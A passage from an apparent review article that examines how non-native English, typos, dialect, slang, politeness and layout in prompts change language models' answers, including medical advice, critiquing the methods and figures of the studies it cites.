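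Real beginners also leave out words that matter, so they would see some of the simulated loss too. That part of the loss is not a weakness of the models, because no reader could prevent it. The 15-to-20-point figures are therefore best read as an upper limit on how much a model loses by misreading a prompt.

The two studies agree better when the prompt is an instruction. IFEval measures how often a reply obeys requirements that a program can check, and there typos at a 70% rate hurt all four models more than beginner's English did. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 74.7% on clean prompts, 74.1% on beginner's English and 55.5% with typos. As in the translation study, simple phrasing kept the instruction clear, while misspellings obscured it. A typical message, however, has typos in far fewer than 70% of its words.

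### Which weaknesses in a prompt matter

Benchmark questions resemble exams more than the messages people send to chatbots. Zhou and colleagues instead used real messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations, and tried to separate the effects of different weaknesses in those messages. Their dataset, FABLE, covers five writing tasks: producing arguments or summaries, editing, personal messages, translation and fiction.

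The researchers had a model, Qwen3-32B, translate users' Chinese messages into English of deliberately varied quality. They set a level from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) for each of their rubric's five dimensions: content, organization, vocabulary, language use (grammar) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capitals and paragraphing). Each message could yield 14 translations, ten with randomly drawn levels and four with the same level on every dimension. Filtering out faulty outputs left 190,911 variants.

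In one example, the lowest-level version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". A better version has the friend "going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". Both then ask for a reply of about 120 words that introduces Chinese food and recommends a dish.

Thirty-four open models answered the same 5,000 variants. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, also scored every reply from 1 to 5, including its own. Zhou and colleagues then fitted an equation of the form

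Q = a + b₁·Content + b₂·Vocabulary + b₃·Language use + b₄·Mechanics + b₅·log₁₀(S) + controls,

where Q is the quality of the reply and S is the size of the model that wrote it, in billions of parameters. The controls are the lengths of the prompt and the reply and the family the model belongs to. Each of the first four coefficients estimates how much the reply improves when the prompt rises one level on that dimension and the rest stays the same. They ranged from 0.04 to 0.14. The coefficient for size was about 0.21, which is the gain from a model ten times larger.

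A one-level difference in a prompt on one dimension is therefore associated with a difference in reply quality equal to between a fifth and two-thirds of the gain from a tenfold larger model. A prompt that is one level worse on all four dimensions would get a reply 0.26 to 0.46 points worse. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a substantial disadvantage for less fluent users. The comparison with model size makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the scoring model rated larger models only slightly higher. A difference of 0.14 on a five-point scale would be hard to notice in any single reply.

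Across the 34 models, poor prompts did not lead to noticeably more misspellings or grammatical mistakes in the replies. But prompts with weaker content, organization and vocabulary got replies that were weaker in the same respects. For example, someone who asks in thin, badly ordered English for help with an email would get a correctly spelt email that is also somewhat thin and badly ordered. The second finding is less general than the first because it rests on three other models, all with 20 billion parameters or fewer.

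The content score is the hardest to interpret. For the lowest level, the translating model had to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". It could only do that by leaving things out, which would give the answering model less information about what the user wants. The scoring model was given a clean translation of the original message instead of the poor version, so it could mark a reply down for missing a detail that the prompt did not contain.

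Zhou and colleagues checked for lost meaning by having people rate how well 100 translations kept the original intent. The average was 4.13 out of 5, and translations with low content levels were not rated noticeably lower. But the sample is too small to rule out a loss of meaning big enough to explain an effect of about a tenth of a point.

The scoring model is a smaller worry. Its scores correlated at only 0.55 with people's, though two people scoring the same replies agreed fairly well. Random scoring errors alone would not create a link with fluency, but a consistent bias could. For example, if the scoring model gave higher scores to long, elaborate replies and fluent prompts drew more elaborate ones, the bias would look like an effect of fluency. The equation controls for length but not for style.

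Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning but different levels of fluency. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better replies, while organization made almost no difference. Better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies, but this is more likely to come from overlap between the scores than from good grammar doing harm. A prompt that scores well on one measure tends to score well on the others, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The other measures predicted over 80% of the variation in organization, so the researchers dropped it from their main equation. They kept it in the comparison of pairs, which makes the individual coefficients there less reliable. This comparison also used only the three smaller models.

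Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gap comes more from higher-level qualities of the prompt than from surface mistakes. But in their main equation, content and mechanics, which includes spelling, had larger effects than vocabulary and grammar. This matches the translation study, in which misspellings mattered more than learner-like phrasing. Zhou and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both results, which is that content and mechanics determine how clearly a request comes across, while richer words and better grammar add little once the request is clear.

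The pattern also varied by task. Grammar and mechanics made little difference for translation requests, and stories were slightly worse when the prompt had better vocabulary.

### Prompts by real non-native speakers

A language model produced both FABLE and the beginner's English questions as imitations. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) instead collected prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers. They showed these people tasks with part of the prompt missing, along with the answer that the finished prompt should produce. In one task, the person saw an absurd statement, such as "I walk under the park", and wrote three possible reasons why it makes no sense, so that a given letter would be the right choice. Because the answer was fixed in advance, native and non-native speakers aimed for the same result in their own words.

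This produced 12,519 prompts for ten tasks. The researchers discarded prompts that misunderstood the task or gave away the answer. They tested the rest on five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and the small open model Qwen1.5-7B. All five are now several generations old, so the results are best treated as evidence about older models.

The gap was small on the five tasks with a single right answer. GPT-4o was right on 94% of native speakers' prompts and 93% of non-native speakers', and the gap for the other models was one point or less. The largest gap, two points for GPT-4o, came from comparing native speakers who had learned English in countries such as the United States and Britain with everyone else.

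On other tasks, non-native speakers did as well or better. In one task, the model read a product review and guessed the star rating the writer had in mind. GPT-4o was right for 84% of non-native speakers' reviews and 77% of native speakers'. When it misjudged a native speaker's review, it usually guessed too high a rating, perhaps because native speakers express criticism less directly.

For tasks such as writing a story ending or paraphrasing a sentence, Reusens and colleagues measured how closely each reply matched the same model's reply to the original prompt. Replies to non-native speakers matched slightly better, but they may not have been better replies. In the paraphrasing task, native speakers reworded sentences freely, while non-native speakers kept the original structure and swapped in synonyms. Staying close to the original would raise the score regardless of the reply's quality.

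Most of the participants described their English as advanced, so the results are weak evidence about beginners. Discarding prompts whose writers had misunderstood the task may also have hidden failures that less fluent users would meet in practice. Even so, this is the most direct measurement of what non-native speakers experience, and the gap was far smaller than in the simulations of beginners.

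### Telling the model that the writer is non-native

Reusens and colleagues then added a line to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, telling the model to respond as if to a native speaker or as if to a non-native speaker. They tried both true and false labels, so the effect of the label can be separated from the effect of the writing. The table gives accuracy on the tasks with a right answer.

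| Model | Native writers: no label / "native" / "non-native" | Non-native writers: no label / "native" / "non-native" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82 / 84 / 83% | 81 / 83 / 81% |
| GPT-4o | 94 / 94 / 94% | 93 / 93 / 93% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 / 87 / 85% | 86 / 86 / 84% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87 / 88 / 63% | 87 / 87 / 63% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 83 / 83 / 83% | 82 / 83 / 82% |

Calling the writer non-native cut Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy by about 24 points. The drop was the same whether or not the writer really was a non-native speaker, so the label had an effect separate from the writing. The other models lost two points at most with the same label, and calling the writer native changed almost nothing.

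Much of Sonnet's drop came from answering in languages other than English. It answered 668 prompts in Spanish, 25 in French and a few in other languages, regardless of the writer's native language. Most of these were in one task, where the model had to choose the sentence that fitted a story. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it followed the instructions or their program could identify the choice, so some Spanish answers may have picked the right sentence and still scored zero. Haiku lost points partly because it explained its choice and mentioned both options. As in the typo experiment on Claude models, changes in the form of the answers lowered scores in a way that looked like a loss of ability.

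A Spanish answer is still useless to someone who cannot read Spanish, but it looks more like a clumsy attempt to help a non-native speaker than like sandbagging. A label like this is also a much cruder signal than the biographies other researchers have tested, in which users describe their country and schooling.

In a final experiment, the researchers asked each model to guess, before doing the task, whether the writer was a native speaker. GPT-4o correctly identified only 436 of the 8,255 non-native prompts and 114 of the 4,264 native ones, and in many of the other cases it declined to guess. Most of the prompts were only about ten words long, so they gave little evidence. When GPT-4o explained a guess, it cited British spellings, grammatical errors and awkward phrases.

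Having to guess first whether the writer was a native speaker lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by nine points for both native and non-native writers, so the gap between them stayed at one point. For GPT-3.5, the gap grew from one point to three. A model can hold an estimate of the writer without stating it, so these guesses do not rule out user inference. But in prompts this short, GPT-4o rarely found enough evidence to identify the writer as native or non-native, even when asked.

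## Do casual wording, tone and messy layout change the answer?

Casual wording makes almost no difference when a language model answers factual questions from memory, but it can cause a search program that finds documents for the model to return the wrong ones. Dialect has a larger effect. When speakers of African American English rewrote reasoning questions in their dialect, most models from 2024 or earlier scored 3 to 12 points lower. Ordinary politeness or rudeness usually changes accuracy by a point or two, and a 2025 result that rude prompts work better disappeared when the same researchers repeated the test. A stray space can change about one answer in twenty, although it gives almost no information about who is asking.

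### Casual wording

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 5,000 questions from each of four collections in a less formal style for their paper *Out of Style*. "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" Nine open models from 2024 answered both versions. When they relied on their own knowledge, they scored nearly the same on each. The prompts may have helped, because each began with two worked examples, one in the original wording and one rewritten.

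The casual versions did worse when a search program first found relevant passages and gave them to the model (retrieval-augmented generation). Averaged over the nine models, scores fell by 7% to 19% of their original level, depending on the collection. The search program caused much of the drop. On a collection of real search-engine queries, casual wording cut the share of useful passages among the top five results by 40% with one search program and by 16% with another. The model can ignore a phrase like "I'm kinda curious", but the phrase can change which passages the search program finds, because the program compares the whole message with its documents.

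Part of the loss also came from the scoring, which looked for the expected words in each reply. On the search-engine queries, the largest Qwen model lost 21% of its score by this measure, but only 4% when another model judged whether the answers were right.

Newer systems let the model decide when to search and what to search for. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested two such systems on six kinds of rewriting, including casual wording, bad grammar and misspelling. Misspelling lowered accuracy most. On questions that need two or more facts, the accuracy of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, fell from 63.4% to 50.6%. The misspellings were heavy, and one printed example had errors in five of its 12 words.

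For QwQ-32B, casual wording changed the number of searches almost exactly as much as misspelling did, but harmed the answers less. Turning the question into a command changed that number nearly as much, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

A small test of a more complex system found no clear effect either. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes testing a drug-research assistant on 70 questions that ranged from very formal to very informal. The most formal questions at first seemed to get the worst answers, but the pattern disappeared when nine runs that had failed for reasons unrelated to wording were excluded. With 9 to 15 questions left per level, the test could have detected only a large effect.

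### Dialect

Dialect changes grammar and idiom as well as formality. As with beginner's English, an automatic rewrite can spoil the question, so the best evidence comes from questions rewritten by people who speak the dialect. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and non-speakers, helped by GPT-4o, checked that they kept the essential information.

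| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9% | 48.0% |
| Average of all 13 models | 59.7% | 52.9% |

Only Llama-3-8B had a loss small enough to be chance. Among the strong models, o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest loss. Stronger models have since replaced all of these.

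About four-fifths of the drop in GPT-4o's score came from the 240 planning questions, which ask how quickly someone can finish a set of steps when some can run at the same time. GPT-4o solved 78% of them in Standard English and 31% in African American English. Its score on the other three groups of problems fell by 0.3 to 5 points. When the researchers told it to think step by step, its score on the dialect versions of the planning questions rose to 66%. That instruction should not have helped so much if GPT-4o had simply been unable to read the dialect. Perhaps the conversational wording made it more likely to answer without working through the problem, but the researchers did not test this.

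Lin and colleagues did test whether the dialect hurts just because it is unfamiliar. They measured each text's perplexity, which is

PP = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)),

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A text full of improbable tokens has a high perplexity. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average was 9.4 for the Standard English problems and 17.5 for the dialect versions. The researchers then added typos to the Standard English problems until their perplexity passed that of the dialect versions. The two larger models in this test did worse on the dialect than on misspelt text of similar perplexity.

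This counts against the simplest version of the distribution-shift explanation, in which the loss depends only on how unusual the text is. It does not show that a negative judgment of the writer caused the loss. Perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so one misread phrase can ruin an answer while barely raising perplexity. The researchers found phrases that models misread. In one programming task, the dialect version said "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name. GPT-4o read this as a general statement and missed that it had to use that name. The grading program runs the code, so a working function under another name would presumably fail. In mathematics, phrases such as "half as much as he be runnin'" led models to misread quantities.

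Asking a model to first restate the problem in Standard English generally raised its scores on both the dialect and Standard English versions. Even with this help, the models scored lower on the dialect versions than they had on the Standard English versions without it.

Automatic rewriting produces smaller losses. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a rule-based program to rewrite questions from three benchmarks in six varieties of English, leaving the answer options unchanged. One grammatical rule turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". GPT-4o-mini lost 0.7 to 2.3 points on the African American English versions and 1.6 to 3.1 on the Singaporean ones. These losses are close to the 2 points that o4-mini lost on native dialects in the study of learner English.

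Pan and colleagues also report much larger drops, of up to about 20 points, but the measure they use for these exaggerates the effect. It counts only questions that the model answered correctly in Standard English, so the score can fall but never rise. Gemma-2B scored 34.1% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, in both Standard and Singaporean English, yet it lost 21.6 points on this measure. Guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores 34% gets many of its correct answers by luck, and it will get some of those questions wrong the second time whatever the wording. The largest drop in overall score, 6.1 points for GPT-4o-mini with Chicano English, is also doubtful. The rules changed only 6,772 of the 11,672 questions, and the drop is the difference between the score on those and the score on all of them.

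Two other tests of dialect versions show how much the results vary. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports average drops of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities when MMLU questions were written in African American English. These drops are far larger than those Pan and colleagues found on the same exam, possibly because the questions were rewritten more heavily. In *EnDive* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on a multiple-choice logic test fell from 83.75% to 78.95% with African American English. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.88% on programming tasks in Chicano English and 74.15% on the same tasks in Standard English. A dialect is unlikely to make a model 13 points better at programming, so chance or the grading probably explains much of that gap.

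### Slang the model does not know

A slang word can lower accuracy because the model has never learned what it means. This gap in knowledge is separate from how the model treats people who use slang. Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) measured the gap in *Far Out* for 377 Australian and Indian expressions, such as "prepone", Indian English for moving an event to an earlier time. They removed the expression from an example sentence and asked seven small models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, to fill the blank.

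The models produced the missing expression 2% of the time, or 4% when told to use slang from the right country. Given four options, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better on Indian slang (54%) than on Australian slang (44%).

The 2% figure understates the models' ability. Many words could fill the blank in "____, I can't believe how much that concert ticket cost!", but only "Far out" counted as correct. Native speakers reviewed 120 of one model's worst answers and found that it often kept the tone of the sentence but chose an expression that people use everywhere. A model may also understand a word that it fails to produce. Choosing among four options is closer to a test of understanding, and the 49% result on that task suggests that small models do have real gaps.

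None of the models had to answer a question that contained slang, so the results do not show how much an unknown word affects the answer. The casual rewrites by Cao and colleagues used words that any model knows, such as "kinda" and "Hey", and models answering from memory did almost as well as before. Together, the two studies suggest that slang does harm mainly when the model does not know the word, but no one has tested familiar and unfamiliar slang on the same questions.

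### An internal feature for informality

A model can detect casual language without answering worse. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for signs of this inside Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, which can often be matched to recognisable concepts. They studied two layers of the model, with 131,072 features at each.

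Slang words differ from ordinary words, so a feature might respond to the word itself and have nothing to do with informality. To avoid this, the researchers collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian around words that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and in "That movie was straight fire". For each feature i, they calculated

Δᵢ = P(feature i is active | slang) − P(feature i is active | literal).

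The researchers listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. Nine features appeared on all three lists at the earlier layer, and 10 did at the later one. When the researchers randomly shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged 0.7 and never exceeded 7. The model therefore seems to have a small set of features for informal language that works across languages, alongside many that are specific to one or two.

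They then tested whether these features affect what the model writes. At each step of the answer, they changed the model's internal state h to

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the average direction of the ten shared features and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α should make the text more casual and a negative one more formal. In English, the model continued "Yo, that party was..." with a sober account of meeting interesting people when pushed towards formality, and with "LIT last night!" when pushed the other way. The push also worked in six languages that the researchers had not used to find the features, including Japanese and Amharic. On a scale from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal), the average score in these languages fell from 0.55 at the strongest formal setting to 0.25 at the strongest informal one. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and agreed only moderately with people, with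 a correlation of 0.62.

These features give the model an internal signal about a text's style that also shapes what it writes next, which is one thing author inference requires. But when the researchers turned the features up or down, they measured only how formal the output was, not whether the model answered questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signal affects accuracy. The features may also respond partly to topic and attitude, since the researchers point out that slang and literal uses of a word differ in these as well as in formality.

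### Polite and rude prompts

In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, the first large test of tone, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, had native speakers rank them, and put more than 5,000 exam questions in each language to several models. In English, GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% with the most polite instruction and 51.9% with the rudest. Llama-2-70B fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. GPT-4 did not get worse, going from 75.8% to 76.5%.

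Almost all of the drop in scores came from the rudest prompts, which included the words "you scumbag". At the next level up in politeness, GPT-3.5 scored 57.1% and Llama-2-70B 51.3%. Yin and colleagues mention, in describing another test, that models may refuse to respond to highly disrespectful prompts. Refusals could explain much of Llama's drop, since a refusal counts as a wrong answer. In the other languages, the rudest prompts lowered GPT-3.5's score by about 5 points in Japanese and made no difference to ChatGLM3, a Chinese model. In English, summaries generally got shorter as the prompts became less polite, but their content matched the reference summaries equally well.

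Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported the opposite effect. They tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, adding opening phrases that ranged from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Averaged over ten runs, the model scored 80.8% with the very polite phrases and 84.8% with the very rude ones, a difference of two questions.

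Dobariya and Kumar found the difference highly significant, but their test compared the ten runs, which all used the same 50 questions. The result shows that GPT-4o answered those questions differently with each tone more often than chance would explain, not that rudeness would help with other questions.

The effect did not replicate when the same researchers reran the 50 questions in February 2026. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite phrases and 82.6% with very rude ones. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), which reports this follow-up, also covers 570 questions from MMLU, with flattery and threats added as two more extremes. One threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table shows accuracy on the 570 questions.

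| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

No tone was best for every model. The neutral version, which has no opening phrase, came first for two models and last for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points but slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. GPT-5-nano is newer than GPT-4o but more sensitive to tone, which is evidence against the researchers' earlier suggestion that more advanced models can ignore it. However, GPT-5-nano is also a very small and cheap model, so size may matter more than age.

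Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by 10 points, more than threats did. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that models respond to being treated well or badly. Both the flattery and the threats were long, odd openings unrelated to the question, which may be why the score fell. The experiment did not test this by including a harmless sentence of the same length, the kind of control Yang and colleagues recommend.

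Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested the same very polite and very rude phrases on 1,446 exam questions with three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout). The very rude version scored lower than the neutral or very polite one in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in only 5. When scores were averaged over the science subjects or over the humanities subjects, the very rude version scored between 0.5 points higher and 1.9 points lower than the neutral one. Only 4 of the 54 comparisons between tones in single subjects were statistically significant, and two or three would be expected by chance. The consistent direction still suggests that insults slightly lower scores.

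However, people rarely insult chatbots in ordinary use. Careless writers mostly leave out courtesies, so the relevant comparison is between the polite and neutral versions. On the 570 questions, dropping "please" changed GPT-4o's score by 0.3 points and no model's score by more than about 2 points.

Tone may matter more when an answer has no single correct form. Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, rated 22,500 replies in three languages on eight qualities, such as clarity and depth, and found that the effect of politeness depended on the model and the language. Such ratings can reflect style rather than quality. When Cao and colleagues made factual questions more polite, the share of replies that exactly matched the expected answer fell by 45% on one set of questions, but the share that contained the answer fell by about 5%, because the models were giving the same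 facts in longer replies.

### Layout

Extra spaces, line breaks and separators between parts of a prompt are weak evidence of a writer's education or skill, because many are invisible on the screen and software often adds them when people copy and paste. If they change a model's answers, the writer's apparent education or skill is probably not the reason. Tran checked altered prompts and found that layout changes also leave the meaning intact. Testing layout changes therefore shows how much answers vary when neither the meaning nor the apparent writer has changed.

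*To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (Cohen, 2024) describes an early test by Abel Salinas and Fred Morstatter of the University of Southern California. It gives the main results for 11 tasks in which a model sorts texts into categories, for example by whether they are sarcastic. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000 answers, or about 5%. Adding a greeting such as "Howdy!" or ending with "Thank you" changed a similar number. Asking for the answer in a particular format changed at least 10%.

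Adding a space to a prompt changes about as many answers as adding "Howdy!", so most of the greeting's effect could come from the prompt being different at all. Some of it could also be random variation between runs of the same prompt. Someone who tested only "Howdy!" could mistake these effects for a reaction to friendliness.

Answers that changed did not always get worse. Some greetings slightly raised accuracy. Prompts that specified no format had the highest overall accuracy, by a full percentage point, and asking for XML, a format for structured data, lowered accuracy by a few points. But a format request is an extra instruction, so this loss is weak evidence about untidy writing. The double-width letters in the Japanese typing study, by contrast, only look untidy, and they did no harm.

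Salinas and Morstatter suspected that answers are most likely to change on texts that are confusing to the model. They tested this with texts whose labels human annotators had disagreed on. Answers to these did change more often, but the link was too weak to explain most of the changes. A small change to the prompt would plausibly matter most when two answers are almost equally probable.

Salinas also suggested that a model might associate greetings with websites where people use them, such as the question-and-answer site Quora, and so give answers more like those found there. That would be a form of author inference, but there is no obvious similar explanation for the effect of a space at the end of a prompt.

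A message typed entirely in capitals can look angry or careless, and a long block of text without punctuation can suggest haste. Some studies add capitals and extra spaces to patients' messages at the same time, although capitals might reveal something about the writer and extra spaces reveal almost nothing.

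## What happens to medical advice when the patient's message is badly written?

Typos, extra spaces and emotional wording change a language model's medical advice more often than repeating the same question does. The best-known study, which tested models from 2023 and 2024, found that altered messages sometimes led models to recommend too little care. Typos did this less than most other changes, and overall accuracy on patients' messages stayed the same. Newer models gave slightly less complete answers to people who asked without medical vocabulary, and a check of 230 answers found no factual errors.

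Many patients do not write the way doctors do. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a national assessment in which only 12% of American adults had proficient health literacy, while 36% had basic skills or less. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 14% of health searches contain typos.

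### The MIT experiment

In 2025, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the study that drew wide attention to the problem. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, started with about 200 patient messages. Some were questions from cancer patients, each with a summary of the patient's medical record, all generated by GPT-4. The rest were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The researchers left out cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically, then made nine altered copies of each message:

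- They swapped the patient's gender or removed all signs of it.
- They added uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") or colourful language ("wow", "really").
- They added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the text entirely in lower case or in capitals.

A small Llama model made the gender and language changes, and simple programmed rules made the other five. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the typos and extra spaces simulate patients with limited English or little technical skill, and the uncertain language simulates patients with health anxiety.

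GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine, each answered every message three times. The smaller Llama 3 then read the replies and recorded three yes-or-no recommendations: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a resource such as a lab test or a referral.

The researchers calculated three rates for each recommendation. The first is how often the advice changed at all. The second is how often it changed towards less care, for example from "see a doctor" to "no need". The third counts reductions in care that were wrong according to clinicians' answers, which were available for 60% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the cancer cases.

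They also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that happened anyway:

excess = rate(altered message against original) − rate(original rerun against original).

This removes the noise floor. The table gives the excess in percentage points, averaged over the four models. Under "manage at home", less care means that the model switched to telling the patient to stay at home.

| Change to the message | Manage at home: any change | Less care | Wrongly less care | See a clinician: any change | Less care | Wrongly less care |
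|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Colourful language had the largest effect on advice about managing at home, raising the rate of changed advice by 12.9 points. About half of those extra changes were towards staying at home, and the rest were towards more care. Typos raised the rate by 7 points, but 6 of those were towards more care, and the 1-point rise in advice to stay at home could be chance. MIT News reports that all nine alterations increased self-management advice by 7 to 9 percent, but that figure is close to the rate of changes in either direction. Advice to stay at home rose by between 1 and 6.5 points.

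Advice about seeing a clinician changed more consistently. All nine alterations made models more likely to drop a recommended visit, by 1.9 to 4.1 points. Typos had the smallest effect, and swapping the patient's gender had the largest. Models could plausibly associate sloppy writing with less education, but that would not explain the effect of changing the patient's gender in a tidy message. Extra spaces, which reveal almost nothing about a writer, also had a larger effect than typos.

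Overall accuracy on these messages did not change. This is consistent with the rise in wrongly reduced care, because that rate doesn't count advice that the altered wording corrected. Patients wrongly told they don't need a visit are still worse off, and missing a serious illness usually does more harm than an unnecessary appointment. Gourabathina and colleagues describe their results as "overall brittleness in the model's behavior, rather than consistent or directional effects".

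When messages contained extra spaces, models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. The researchers also removed all gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and they found similar gaps between patients the model took for women and those it took for men. The models may have been inferring gender from the messages and answering differently because of it. But their guesses presumably depended on what the patients described as well as how they wrote, so the gaps may reflect differences in the patients' complaints.

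The labelling adds some uncertainty because a small model turned the free-text replies into yes or no, although the researchers checked samples of its labels by hand. Models tend to echo a user's style, so a colourful message may have led to a reply that was harder to label, even if the advice was the same.

### Seven points for almost any change

The second part of the study tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, mostly from American medical licensing exams, with some from dermatology. Models diagnosed each case from the written description and through simulated consultations in which another AI played the patient. GPT-4 extracted each diagnosis and compared it with the clinicians' answer. The researchers did not test uncertain or colourful language here, because clinicians had written the cases. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, for two of the four settings.

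| Change to the case | Written description | Consultation of several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| Extra spaces | −8.7 | −9.1 |
| All lower case | −7.7 | −7.2 |
| All capitals | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Exclamation marks | −5.2 | −7.6 |
| Gender swapped | −7.7 | −7.4 |
| Gender removed | −8.5 | −7.3 |

These losses are large and statistically significant, but they are surprisingly similar. If models gave worse diagnoses because the writer seemed careless, typos should lower scores more than changing "he" to "she" does. If models misread damaged words, typos should lower scores more than exclamation marks, which leave words intact. Neither explanation predicts that seven such different changes would all lower scores by between 5 and 9 points.

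None of the altered cases matches the original text word for word. Exam questions circulate widely online, so a model may have seen some in training and recall the answers more easily when the wording is exact. If so, any edit would lower the score, and part of the original accuracy would have come from memory. The researchers may also have run or graded the original and altered cases differently without noticing. They tested neither explanation. Testing a clean paraphrase of the same cases, the control that Yang and colleagues recommend, would have shown whether the drop in accuracy depends on untidy writing at all.

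Gourabathina and colleagues also conclude that conversation amplifies the problem, since accuracy fell here but not on the patient messages. But accuracy fell about as much when the model simply read the written case (7.5 points on average) as in the other settings (6.9 to 7.6 points). The two parts of the study also used different cases and scored different tasks, which could explain why only one of them showed a loss.

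### Models and clinicians on the same cases

A patient's wording could reasonably change a doctor's advice too, so the group went on to compare models with people. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same three questions from four models and 36 American medical students. Three students read each of 800 texts, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The alterations covered gender, uncertain and colourful language, and GPT-4's rewriting of cases as conversations or summaries, but not typos.

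To measure stability, the researchers calculated the mutual information between the advice on the original text and the advice on the altered one:

I = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where a is the yes-or-no advice on the original, b is the advice on the altered version, and the sum covers all four combinations. A high value means that the first answer is a good guide to the second. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison, and the researchers conclude that gender and style influence models more than people.

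This measure also gives low scores to models whose answers rarely vary. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral. A model that answers "no" to home care for every original and altered message never changes its advice, yet its mutual information is zero, because a constant answer carries no information. A student who answers "yes" half the time and changes one answer in ten when the message is altered would score about 0.37. The students' higher scores may therefore show that their answers were more varied, and are weak evidence that their answers were steadier.

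The rewrites also changed the messages' content as well as their tone. In one case, a cancer patient writes that she almost passed out when she got up, and asks what she can do to feel better. The uncertain version adds that "it could be nothing" and suggests low blood pressure as a cause. The colourful version asks whether she should go to the emergency room. On average, colourful language lengthened the texts by almost half, and uncertain language by more than half. A doctor might reasonably take some of those additions into account.

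When given GPT-4's summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and ordered about 20% fewer resources, while the models' average advice barely changed. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms.

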